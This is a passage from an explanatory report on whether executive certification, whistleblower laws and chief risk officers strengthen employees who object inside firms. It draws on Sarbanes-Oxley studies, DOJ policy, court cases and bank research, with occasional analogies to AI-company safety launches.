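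The finance chief faces much the same choice as the head of security in the earlier calculation, where a heavier penalty alone did little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chief executive wants to overstate profits. If the finance chief refuses to sign, she has a 50% chance of being dismissed and losing $2 million in future pay, an average cost of $1 million. If she signs, there is a 2% chance that someone discovers the fraud. The Act doubles what she would then lose, from $5 million to $10 million, which raises the average cost of signing from $100,000 to $200,000. That is still less than the cost of refusing, so she signs with or without the Act. An outside job offer would reduce the cost of retaliation, whereas the law in the earlier calculation made retaliation less likely.

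A rival company then offers her a similar job, which reduces the cost of dismissal from $2 million to $300,000. Refusing now costs her $150,000, and she refuses. Without the Act, she would have signed despite the offer, because signing would have cost her only $100,000. In this example, the legal duty changes her decision only once she can afford to lose her job.

The Act could also work through the chief executive. He signs the accounts too, so he may stop asking for the extra $5 million. The accounts would then improve even though the finance chief was no better able to resist him.

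### Manipulation before and after the Act

Researchers distinguish two ways of managing earnings. The first uses accruals, the entries that record income and costs before any cash moves. Suppose customers owe a firm $500 million and it expects not to collect 5% of that. If it lowers the estimate to 3%, this year's profit rises by $10 million, although customers have paid nothing more. The second changes the business itself. The firm might cancel $10 million of research in December, or offer discounts that pull next year's sales into this one. The accounts are then accurate, though the decision may have hurt the company.

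Baker and colleagues, whose 2019 study Wu discusses, examined how the relative power of the chief executive and the finance chief related to manipulation before and after the 2002 Act. Firms whose chief executive dominated the finance chief used more accrual manipulation before the Act, but this link faded afterwards. Firms whose finance chief was more powerful used more real manipulation in both periods. Powerful finance chiefs also restrained powerful chief executives' use of accruals in both periods, while powerful chief executives restrained real manipulation only before the Act.

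These results fit the view that having to sign the accounts made dominant chief executives more careful about accruals. They also suggest a limit to certification, since both executives can truthfully sign accounts that record a needless cut in research. An AI developer whose officers had to certify its safety tests could respond similarly, by moving risky work to areas the tests do not cover. But the comparison behind these results includes no companies exempt from the Act. Auditors, investors and boards all became more suspicious after Enron, and any of them could have made accrual manipulation less attractive.

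Florackis and Sainani (2021), in *Can CFOs resist undue pressure from CEOs to manage earnings?*, found less earnings management at firms whose finance chiefs were better placed to resist pressure from the chief executive. The chief executive's financial incentives to manipulate earnings also mattered less at these firms. This is what one would expect if resistance works, but good accounting may also be the cause of a finance chief's power. Companies that already report honestly may attract independent finance chiefs and be more willing to give them board seats and high pay, which would produce much the same pattern.

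### What an award did for finance chiefs

Wu got around this problem by using an award for finance chiefs. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks financial analysts to vote for the best finance chiefs in each business sector, and usually the top three win. Wu compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers from 2009 to 2018, a regression discontinuity like the one described earlier for firm size. Only a few votes separate third place from fourth, so the two groups should be similar in ability and honesty. The magazine publishes only the winners' names, so the near-losers get no publicity.

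Winning made them more likely both to be promoted at their own company and to move up to another, often into one of its top jobs. They could therefore leave more easily, and their employers had more reason to keep them happy.

Their companies' accounts changed too. Wu measured discretionary accruals, the part of a firm's accruals that a statistical model cannot explain from its ordinary business. In the two years after the award, their size was 0.0106 lower at the winners' firms than at the near-losers', a difference of about a quarter of the sample average of 0.04. The reduction was clearest for accruals that raised profits, which a chief executive with shares to sell would want.

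When Wu split the firms by the chief executive's power, discretionary accruals fell by 0.017 under powerful chief executives, while the effect under the others was smaller and statistically insignificant. This is consistent with the award helping finance chiefs resist pressure, since it would matter less where they face little pressure. It also weakens the rival explanation that award-winning firms attract more scrutiny from investors, which should have affected both groups. However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ.

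Wu also did not find that winners replaced accruals with real manipulation, which conflicts with Baker and colleagues' findings on powerful finance chiefs. Wu's design is better at identifying cause, but it covers finance chiefs whom analysts already admired. One unknown outside the company might use new power differently.

Every finance chief in Wu's sample was already signing certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the improvement of a quarter came on top of any effect of signing. This suggests that the formal duty had left many of them unable to refuse. The award added a better chance of finding another job. Wu recommends that companies make finance chiefs more independent and limit the chief executive's control over subordinates' hiring, pay and dismissal. A law could aim at the same thing, for instance by guaranteeing a year's pay to a finance chief who loses her post after refusing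 to sign. Nobody has tested such a guarantee, and it may matter less to her than a good offer from another employer.

### Who takes the blame when the accounts were wrong

Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, found that boards at one group of firms replaced chief executives less often after a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. This is the opposite of what we would expect if certification made chief executives more accountable. Section 404 of the Act requires outside experts to review a company's internal controls, but companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were exempt. The researchers compared exempt firms with slightly larger ones that had to comply, 84 companies in all.

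After adjusting for size, press coverage, the severity of the error and other factors, the researchers estimated that covered firms became 26% less likely to replace the chief executive after a restatement than before the Act, while exempt firms became 45% more likely. Their explanation is close to Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance. The stricter rules make a covered firm look respectable, so its board can keep the chief executive, while an exempt firm has to do something visible. Neither group changed how often it replaced the finance chief, who had more direct control over the faulty figures, so the researchers think the dismissals of chief executives were largely for show.

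The estimated fall among covered firms depends on the study's adjustments. Without them, 6 of 27 covered firms (22%) replaced the chief executive before the Act and 8 of 34 (24%) did so afterwards. Among exempt firms, the unadjusted rate rose from 1 of 6 (17%) to 8 of 17 (47%), and one more replacement before the Act would have doubled the starting rate. The result disappears when the researchers test a false cutoff of $60 million or $90 million, which supports the finding. But exempt firms still had to file signed certifications, so the study is evidence about reviews of internal controls, not about the signature. In earlier work on a broader set of companies, the same three researchers found that the Act made boards more likely to replace the chief executive after a restatement.

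Finance chiefs may have taken more of the blame. Burks (2010), in *Disciplinary measures in response to restatements after Sarbanes-Oxley*, found that boards moved from dismissing chief executives towards cutting their bonuses. This was reasonable because restatements had become less serious, yet boards appeared to punish finance chiefs more severely than before. According to a summary from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, Burks left out cases of obvious fraud, and boards may find a finance chief cheaper to replace than a chief executive. The summary adds that tougher discipline could make finance chiefs watch the accounts more closely but also make the job less attractive.

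Denton Collins and colleagues reached a different result on dismissals. They compared 167 companies that restated earnings downwards before the Act with 196 that did so after it, according to strategy+business. In both periods, finance chiefs at restating firms were more likely to lose their jobs, and the University of Arkansas reported little evidence that the Act had changed this in *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover*. However, finance chiefs who left after a restatement had more trouble finding work once the Act was in force, according to the magazine *CFO*.

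Other employers may have punished bad accounts more reliably than prosecutors did. That gives a finance chief a stronger reason to refuse a false figure if she expects someone to discover it, but the chief executive can still dismiss her for refusing. And if boards blame her while he loses only a bonus, he has less reason to stop asking for false figures.

### Separating the signature from the rest of the Act

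*Unfulfilled Promise of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304* (2015) quotes a federal appeals court's description of the Act as "bundling together a large number of diverse and independent statutes". Besides the two certifications and the reviews of internal controls, the Act created a new regulator for auditors, required independent audit committees, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, let the SEC recover some executive pay after restatements, and protected whistleblowers. If accounts improved in 2004, any of these provisions could have been the reason. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) doubted the value of four of the Act's governance mandates, including executive certification.

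Restatements were already rising before the Act, which makes its effect harder to isolate. A Treasury Department study counted 90 restatements in 1997 and 1,577 in 2006. The increase sped up in 2001, before Congress passed the Act, and companies outside the major stock exchanges accounted for most of it. The increase could reflect more false accounts or auditors who were better at finding them.

An SEC order of 27 June 2002 comes close to isolating the effect of the signature. Issued a month before the Act became law, it required the top executives of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear to their accounts. Griffin (2003), in work with David Lont, found unusually large share price movements when the SEC issued the order, when the Act passed and when companies first filed their sworn statements. Bhattacharya and colleagues found nothing unusual around the filing dates. Griffin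 objected that their study had not controlled for earnings announcements and had compared firms that filed on time with firms that also filed, only later.

Even if Griffin is right, his method measures the size of price movements and ignores their direction, so it can show that investors noticed the signatures but not whether they were worried or reassured. The first round of sworn statements also led to fewer corrected accounts than some people had expected. In principle, researchers could compare companies just above and just below $1.2 billion in revenue. But the SEC extended certification to all public companies on 29 August, so the two groups differed for only about two months, which is too short to see whether finance chiefs had started winning more arguments.

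### Compliance officers sign too

In March 2022 the Justice Department extended the idea to chief compliance officers. Kenneth Polite, then head of its Criminal Division and a former compliance chief, announced that prosecutors settling criminal cases with companies would consider requiring both the chief executive and the compliance chief to sign a certification at the end of the settlement period. They would certify that the compliance programme was reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations of the law, and that it worked. If a company reported on its own progress without an outside monitor, the two might also have to certify that its reports were true and complete.

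Polite announced the measure in *Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite Jr. Delivers Remarks*. He wanted compliance officers to have "the data, access, and voice" they needed and said the measure was "not punitive in nature". Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Compliance Chiefs Gain 'Stature' in DOJ Policy Shift* (2022) likewise described it as an effort to give compliance officers more authority to voice concerns.

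The reasoning is plausible, perhaps more so than for Sarbanes-Oxley. Suppose a company's settlement ends in June, and its compliance chief has not seen the records of payments to its agents in Kazakhstan. She can refuse to sign until she has. Without her signature the company has not met its obligations, and prosecutors can extend the agreement, so management has a reason to show her the records. Her refusal harms the company in a way that a finance chief's private objection usually does not. Management could still try to replace her in May with someone who would ask fewer questions, although a change so close to the deadline might make prosecutors suspicious.

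By June 2022 the department had confirmed the policy, and an official said it would most likely go into every settlement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Empowering Chief Compliance Officers?* (2022). The mining and trading company Glencore had accepted such a term in May, when it pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. Its chief executive and compliance chief must certify the company's compliance programme 30 days before the end of a three-year monitorship. The agreement treats the certification as a statement to the government, so knowingly lying in it is a federal crime.

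Many compliance officers disliked the idea. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) warned that those who signed might face a greater risk of personal liability, and advised them to collect supporting documents first. Brasseur (2022) reported that the department's inconsistent explanations had not calmed compliance officers' fears. Security officers have had similar worries about their own liability. A compliance chief with a small budget and no seat at senior meetings may gain little from the right to refuse to sign, yet she takes on a new risk of criminal liability. Corporate Compliance Insights published another objection, that certification comes too late once a company has broken the law, and a proposal to amend Sarbanes-Oxley to cover compliance programmes at companies that had done nothing wrong.

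Policy has since moved towards settling fewer cases. In May 2025 the department guaranteed that it would not prosecute companies that report their own offences and meet its other conditions, and it sharply limited the use of outside monitors (Gaskin, 2025). A company that escapes prosecution this way has no settlement for its compliance chief to certify. Paul, Weiss counted 21 guilty pleas and eight agreements to defer or forgo prosecution in 2025 (*Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*), so at most 29 corporate cases could have carried a certification, in a country with thousands of listed companies. In March 2026 the department extended the 2025 approach to all its prosecutors, replacing the policies of individual offices (Venable, *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework*, 2026). The department has archived Polite's speech with a warning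 that it may be outdated, and it is hard to tell how often prosecutors still ask for the signature.

The department still says it wants strong compliance staff. In October 2026 the new head of the Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, urged boards and top executives to give them ample resources (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). The same month, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reported that a Corporate Enforcement Section would monitor whether companies keep the promises in their settlements. On 4 December, Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) reported new guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI.

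## Do whistleblower laws strengthen people who object inside the firm?

A finance chief who refuses to sign false accounts may lose her job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to protect employees of listed companies from such retaliation, and in 2010 Congress added cash rewards for people who report fraud to the government. Dworkin writes in *SOX and Whistleblowing* that Congress clearly meant whistleblowing to be an integral part of enforcing the Act.

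Whistleblower laws can bring information to the authorities, and they can also make an objection inside the firm riskier for managers to ignore. Suppose a controller at a listed company finds $10 million of sales that never happened. If she tells the SEC, it may investigate and fine the company. If she tells the finance chief instead, he may remove the false sales because she could still go to the SEC. Regulation through internal dissenters needs managers to respond in this way. But a law can help detect a lot of fraud and still do little for someone who wants to win the argument at work and keep her job.

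Figures on fraud alone rarely show why a whistleblower law reduced it. If the share of companies with false accounts fell from 10% to 7% after a new whistleblower reward was introduced, managers might have started giving way to their controllers, or they might just be afraid of tips to the SEC. To tell which, a researcher would need the companies' own records of complaints and of what management did about each one.

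### Protection against retaliation

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for reporting suspected fraud. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the labour department that investigates complaints of such retaliation, reproduces the section in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The employee is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she reasonably believes that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it breaks an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, Congress, her supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct, so the section protects a controller who speaks only to her finance chief.

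If the company dismisses the whistleblower, she has 180 days to complain to the labour department. If the department does not issue a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot use her employment contract to force her into private arbitration.

A dismissed whistleblower has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. The company then escapes liability only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that closed her whole department might do this by producing a closure plan that predates her report. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

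### A channel to the board

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously.

This part of the Act comes closest to strengthening dissent inside the firm, because the controller can go past a finance chief who ignores her to people who can overrule him. But the section does not require the committee to tell the SEC when it rejects a complaint, so it is weaker than an overruling report. According to theRacetotheBottom, a corporate law site, regulators exercise little control over how companies design these channels and do little to monitor their use. A company can probably comply by setting up a hotline that nobody trusts, the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman's theory predicts.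 A controller who stays anonymous also cannot easily sit down with the directors and take them through the invoices.

### Rewards for telling the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the reward programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that people who voluntarily provide original information can share an award of 10% to 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. If the controller's tip led to a $20 million penalty and the company paid in full, she would receive between $2 million and $6 million. If the company could not pay, she would get nothing, as happened to one whistleblower with a valid claim in 2025.

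In fiscal year 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The number of recipients barely changed, so the total fell because the average award was smaller. The SEC also issued final orders in 2025 denying awards to 275 people.

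The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Only 11% of tips were about companies' disclosures and accounts, while more than half were about market manipulation or fraudulent investment offerings. Tipsters also don't have to work for the company they report. The number of tips is therefore a poor measure of how often employees object, and an even poorer measure of how often managers listen.

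### *Digital Realty*: the price of reporting only to management

Dodd-Frank also has its own protection against retaliation, which is more generous than Section 806. An employee can sue in federal court without going through the labour department first, has longer to do so, and can recover double her lost pay with interest. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, describes how the Court decided who qualifies. Somers, an employee of Digital Realty, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. He argued that Dodd-Frank still protected him because it refers to disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include internal ones.

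In February 2018 the Court ruled against him unanimously. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", and the justices held that they had to follow that definition. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the awards and the protection work together to encourage people to "tell the SEC", according to the ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules*. The decision left Section 806 to protect employees who report only internally.

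Suppose the controller earns $200,000 a year, complains only to her finance chief, and is out of work for two years after he dismisses her. Under Section 806 she can recover $400,000 in lost pay, plus interest. If she had also sent the SEC a tip before he dismissed her, she could claim $800,000 plus interest under Dodd-Frank. As the Court read the law, she could claim this larger sum even if the company punished her for the internal complaint. A careful lawyer would therefore probably advise her to write to the SEC before she speaks to her boss.

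The US Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition because it expected a broader one to bring many costly lawsuits. Vanatko notes that commentators thought the narrow one could also hurt companies, since employees might now go to the SEC before giving management a chance to fix the problem.

### *Murray*: what a dismissed employee has to prove

Trevor Murray joined the bank UBS in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. As SEC rules required, he signed a certification of the sort described in the previous section, stating that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make his reports more supportive of their business strategies. He told his supervisor, who told him not to alienate the desk and to write what the business line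 wanted.

Murray complained in December 2011 and again in January 2012, and UBS dismissed him about a month later, although his supervisor had recently given him a strong performance review. Section 806 had been law for nearly a decade and covered objections like his, but his supervisor still did not back him. This is one case, and cases reach court only when the protection has failed to prevent a dispute.

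A jury awarded Murray $903,300. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that an employee must show that her report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore her ill will. UBS and its supporters had argued that this rule would make innocent employers liable for ordinary staffing decisions. The Court replied that an innocent employer could defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

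The Supreme Court's ruling in Murray's case helped employees who report only internally, because after *Digital Realty* they rely on Section 806 for protection. Few managers write down that they want revenge, and many could honestly say that they had nothing against an employee like Murray and only wanted someone who got on better with the traders. Under the ruling, that is no defense if the employee's complaint was part of the reason they wanted someone else.

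The case then went back to the appeals court, and Murray lost again (*Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC*, 2d Cir. 2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Two of the three appeals judges held that this definition was too broad, because a report must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing an employee who has complained. Her complaint affected how the company handled the dismissal, but it may have played no part in the decision to dismiss her.

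The distinction is reasonable in principle, though it may matter less in practice than the cost of another trial. During deliberations, the jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final decision or also someone whose contribution was merely "I'm not fighting for him". A manager in a large organisation can retaliate this way, by declining to defend a subordinate when the firm is cutting jobs. It is hard to prove what caused the dismissal, whichever wording the judge uses.

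The 2025 decision cancelled the jury's award and another $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). Murray told the Supreme Court that at least ten other appeals courts used the broader definition. In November 2025 the Court refused to hear the case, leaving him without a judgment in his favour almost fourteen years after his first complaint (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit*, 2025). The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling still stands for other whistleblowers, but employees in New York, where much of the American finance industry operates, now face a stricter test of causation.

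### How claimants fare

Employees rarely won early cases under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, the law professor Moberly coded more than 700 decisions. These included 470 cases that employees filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and all 236 administrative appeals filed up to June 2006, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. OSHA decided 361 of the cases and found for the employee in 13 of them, or 3.6%. Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation* adds that only 6.5% of the appeals to the labour department's judges succeeded. Those judges had ruled for an employee in only six cases. A review board above them had overturned three of the six rulings and had never itself ruled for a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower. Moberly found that officials had interpreted the law strictly.

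Moberly wrote in a later review, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had appeared to offer the broadest protection then available to whistleblowers in private companies. By June 2010 the labour department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, a success rate of 2.3%, the Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported. The results disappointed people who had expected a great deal from the Act. Employers' lawyers blamed the quality of the complaints.

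The latest official breakdown covers the fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Adding up the annual figures that OSHA publishes for Sarbanes-Oxley gives 803 outcomes.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| The parties settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10% |

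Moberly's 3.6% counts only cases that OSHA decided. On the same basis the recent figure is 9 out of 475, or 1.9%, so employees' chances of an outright win have not improved. Far more complainants settled than won, and about one in five did one or the other. The figures do not include the size of the settlements, some of which may have been for a few months' pay. They also omit the results of the 89 cases that went to court, which may include some of the strongest claims.

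A low success rate can be consistent with an effective law. If Section 806 deterred companies from punishing anyone with a good case, OSHA would receive mainly weak complaints and dismiss most of them. But employees filed only 683 complaints in those six years, or about 114 a year from all the listed companies in the country. That could mean that retaliation is rare, that few employees object, or that most who suffer retaliation don't think a complaint is worth the trouble. Moberly's and Murray's results make the last explanation plausible.

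OSHA also has fewer staff to investigate complaints. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey LLP reports in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. New complaints under the 25 laws OSHA enforces reached 3,352 in 2025, or about 29 per employee, compared with 22 in 2023. The 2027 budget proposal would move Sarbanes-Oxley cases and 38 of the 114 employees to a new civil rights office within the labour department.

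### What management remains free to do

Section 806 regulates how a company treats the person who objects, but it does not require anyone to act on her objection. If the head of security in the launch example had this protection, the chief executive could keep her on full pay and launch the model on Monday without violating Section 806. If he dismissed her, she could spend the next year pursuing back pay while customers used the model. None of the remedies can delay a launch or stop the company from issuing a false report.

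The protection can still make her more willing to speak, but compensation alone does little. In the earlier calculation, silence cost her an average of $50,000, while objecting cost $300,000 because she faced a 30% chance of losing $1 million. Suppose that after a dismissal she has a one in five chance of a $500,000 settlement. Her average loss from dismissal falls to $900,000 and the cost of objecting falls to $270,000, so she still keeps quiet. For her to object, the chance of retaliation would have to fall below about 5.6%, so the law has to deter most dismissals. We cannot tell from the complaint figures whether it does. The settlement would cost the company an average of $100,000 per dismissal plus lawyers' fees, which is little to a firm that expects to gain $20 million from launching on time.

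Her objection would probably fall outside Section 806, because leaking passwords in 3 of 200 trials makes a model dangerous but is not shareholder fraud. The section might cover her if the company were listed and had told investors that the model never leaked passwords in testing. Even then, it would protect her for reporting the false statement, and the company could correct it and launch the model anyway. Recent AI whistleblower laws try to cover some dangers that are not yet illegal.

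Protection can be broader than this. Conn Maciel Carey describes the Occupational Safety and Health Act as protecting employees who raise concerns about health and safety at work. In the six years to 2023, about 27% of complainants under that act won or settled, compared with 21% under Sarbanes-Oxley. The two groups work in different jobs for different employers, so the gap may have nothing to do with the wording of the laws. Still, it is no evidence that officials find safety complaints harder to handle than fraud complaints.

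The controller's position is stronger when the conduct is illegal, because she can threaten to report it outside the company. Suppose the false sales in Ohio would be worth $1 million to the company. If management ignores her, there is a 50% chance that she tells the SEC, and if she does, a 20% chance that the company pays $15 million in penalties and legal costs. Ignoring her therefore costs $1.5 million on average, more than the false sales are worth, so management corrects the accounts. A reward that makes her more likely to go to the SEC also makes her harder to ignore at work. Threatening to go to the SEC gives an employee no leverage against a lawful but dangerous launch, because the SEC has nothing to punish.

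### Do rewards draw people away from internal channels?

Critics worry that an employee who can earn millions from the SEC will not bother to tell her manager. The award rules give this worry some support, because the SEC pays only after a successful enforcement action. If a controller persuades the finance chief to remove false sales before the company publishes its accounts, there is no fraud to report and she earns nothing. If she says nothing inside the firm and the SEC later collects $20 million on her tip, she may receive $6 million. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, which discourages her from waiting for the fraud to grow but gives her no reason to prevent it.

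The SEC does not require whistleblowers to report internally, but it encourages them to do so: it can pay a higher percentage to someone who used the company's own compliance system. Since December 2020, however, it has also presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% when the award would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her. On a $10 million penalty, the controller would normally get $3 million whether or not she had spoken to her managers first. The bonus for internal reporting matters mainly in larger cases. On a $50 million penalty, an increase from 20% to 25% would be worth another $2.5 million to her.

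The best figure on what whistleblowers do comes from data that the SEC gave the Supreme Court in *Digital Realty*. About 80% of the people who received awards in 2016 had reported internally before they went to the SEC. This is fairly strong evidence that rewards do not routinely replace internal reports, but it has gaps. Award winners are a tiny and unusual group, and the SEC's preference for internal reporting may have influenced who won and how they behaved. The figure also predates the Court's 2018 ruling in the case, which gave employees a new reason to contact the SEC early. The SEC's report for 2025 contains no comparable percentage.

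The same figure is less encouraging about whether objecting inside the firm works. Most of these people had objected at work but still went to the SEC, in cases that led to sanctions of more than $1 million. In at least some of those cases, managers probably heard the objection and carried on. But employees whose managers listened and corrected the problem would never appear in the SEC's data, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often internal objections succeed.

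## Do chief risk officers make banks safer?

A bank pays its chief risk officer to object, whereas a controller who exposes false sales takes a risk that her job doesn't require. The risk officer estimates what the whole bank could lose on its loans, trades and investments, and warns the chief executive and the board when the figure looks too high. Large American banks have been required to have a chief risk officer since 2015. Researchers have compared banks with and without one, and banks where the officer is strong or weak.

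### What the rules require

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress concluded that bank boards had failed to watch risk. The Dodd-Frank Act required listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the duty to appoint a chief risk officer came later. The Federal Reserve proposed that rule in 2011 for companies with at least $50 billion in assets, completed it in March 2014, and gave them until 1 January 2015 to comply.

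An independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least once a quarter and include someone with experience of managing risk. The chief risk officer must know how to assess a bank's risks and must report directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Reporting to both protects her position. If the chief executive dismisses her warning that the bank owns too many long-term bonds, she can take it to the directors. These requirements do not give her the power to veto a purchase.

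Congress raised the asset threshold for the committee to $50 billion in 2018, and the Federal Reserve revised its own rules the following year. A bank with $20 billion in assets that had to form a committee by July 2015 could therefore abolish it a few years later.

European Union law protects the officer's job more directly. Under Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The chief executive cannot dismiss the officer without the board's approval, but may be able to persuade the board to give it. According to the earlier model, this should make retaliation less likely. The main studies all use American banks, so they do not test the effect of this rule.

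### Three studies with different answers

Researchers usually judge a bank's risk from its share price. Tail risk is the average fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). Volatility is how widely daily returns vary, up or down. Both measure risk to shareholders, but depositors, other banks and taxpayers may bear much of the cost when a bank fails.

Three research teams made different comparisons and got different results. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that banks with strong risk management had lower tail risk (the risk of rare, very large losses). Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an exchange rate). Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that forcing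 banks to create the post made no clear difference.

| Study | Banks | Years | Comparison | Main measure of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 | 1995–2010 | Strong and weak risk functions | Tail risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 | 1995–2010 | Banks with and without the officer | Holdings of derivatives |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 | 2005–2015 | Banks that had to add the post and banks that already had it | Volatility |

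### Banks with strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts about each bank. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether she ranks as an executive, whether she is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent member who has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. The researchers combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights them to produce the single score that captures as much as possible of the variation between banks, so they did not have to decide how much each fact should count.

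Suppose two banks each have a chief risk officer. At the first, the officer is an executive who earns $1.5 million, compared with the chief executive's $4 million, and a committee that includes a former banker meets every month. At the second, the officer ranks below the executives, and the committee meets four times a year and has no members who have worked in finance. The first bank scores much higher, although both have filled the post. Powerful officers were fairly rare in the sample. The officer was among the bank's five best-paid people in only about a fifth of the observations.

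Banks that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on a bad day. With the higher score, the fall would be about 4.1% to 4.4%. For a bank whose shares are worth $10 billion, the loss would be roughly $25 million to $62 million smaller on each of the worst days. The effect is modest, but the banks that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

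A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would deserve little credit for the bank's safety. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. The link remained, and the 13.2% figure comes from this comparison. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a bank could have grown more cautious in, say, 2003 and changed both its lending and its risk department as a result.

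They therefore also used the reaction of other banks of similar size to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. A bank probably strengthened its risk function if those banks did, but their decisions should not otherwise have affected its risk years later. This test also linked stronger risk functions to lower risk. It is less convincing if regulators put the same pressure on banks of similar size, because that pressure could also have changed their lending. The researchers thought that both explanations probably applied and were very difficult to separate.

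They also found that banks that did badly in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks of their size, and did not strengthen them any faster. If the banks that most need a strong risk officer are the least likely to appoint one voluntarily, a law may be needed to make them do so.

The evidence that a chief risk officer makes a bank safer on her own is weaker than the main result suggests. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the committee's oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk once they compared each bank with itself over time. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better committees, while higher profits were associated with better-paid officers. The study supports strong risk management as a package, but it does not show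 that a powerful officer could achieve the same with a weak committee.

### Risk officers who favoured risk

Many banks promoted their risk experts to executive rank in the early 2000s to show they were complying with new laws, according to a University of Toronto account of Pernell's work. Banks with a chief risk officer then used more credit derivatives and more privately negotiated options and swaps, but not more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

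One of the two reasons Pernell and her co-authors give is that risk managers wanted to maximise the risk-adjusted return, which is roughly the profit a bank earns for each dollar it puts at risk. In the boom of the 1990s banks saw less need for people who prevented losses, so risk managers presented themselves as people who could raise profits.

Suppose a bank limits its risk to $100 million, and its current trades earn $6 million a year while putting $60 million at risk. A risk officer who mainly wants to prevent a disaster will value the unused $40 million as a margin for error. One who maximises risk-adjusted return may approve swaps that earn another $5 million a year and put another $35 million at risk. The bank would then earn 11.6 cents for each dollar at risk instead of 10, an improvement by her standard. But it could also lose 58% more than before, and would have only $5 million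 of margin left if she had misjudged the swaps. New derivatives are easy to misjudge because they have little history. Pernell told Newswise (2017) that risk officers had cut such margins because they believed the margins did nothing for shareholders.

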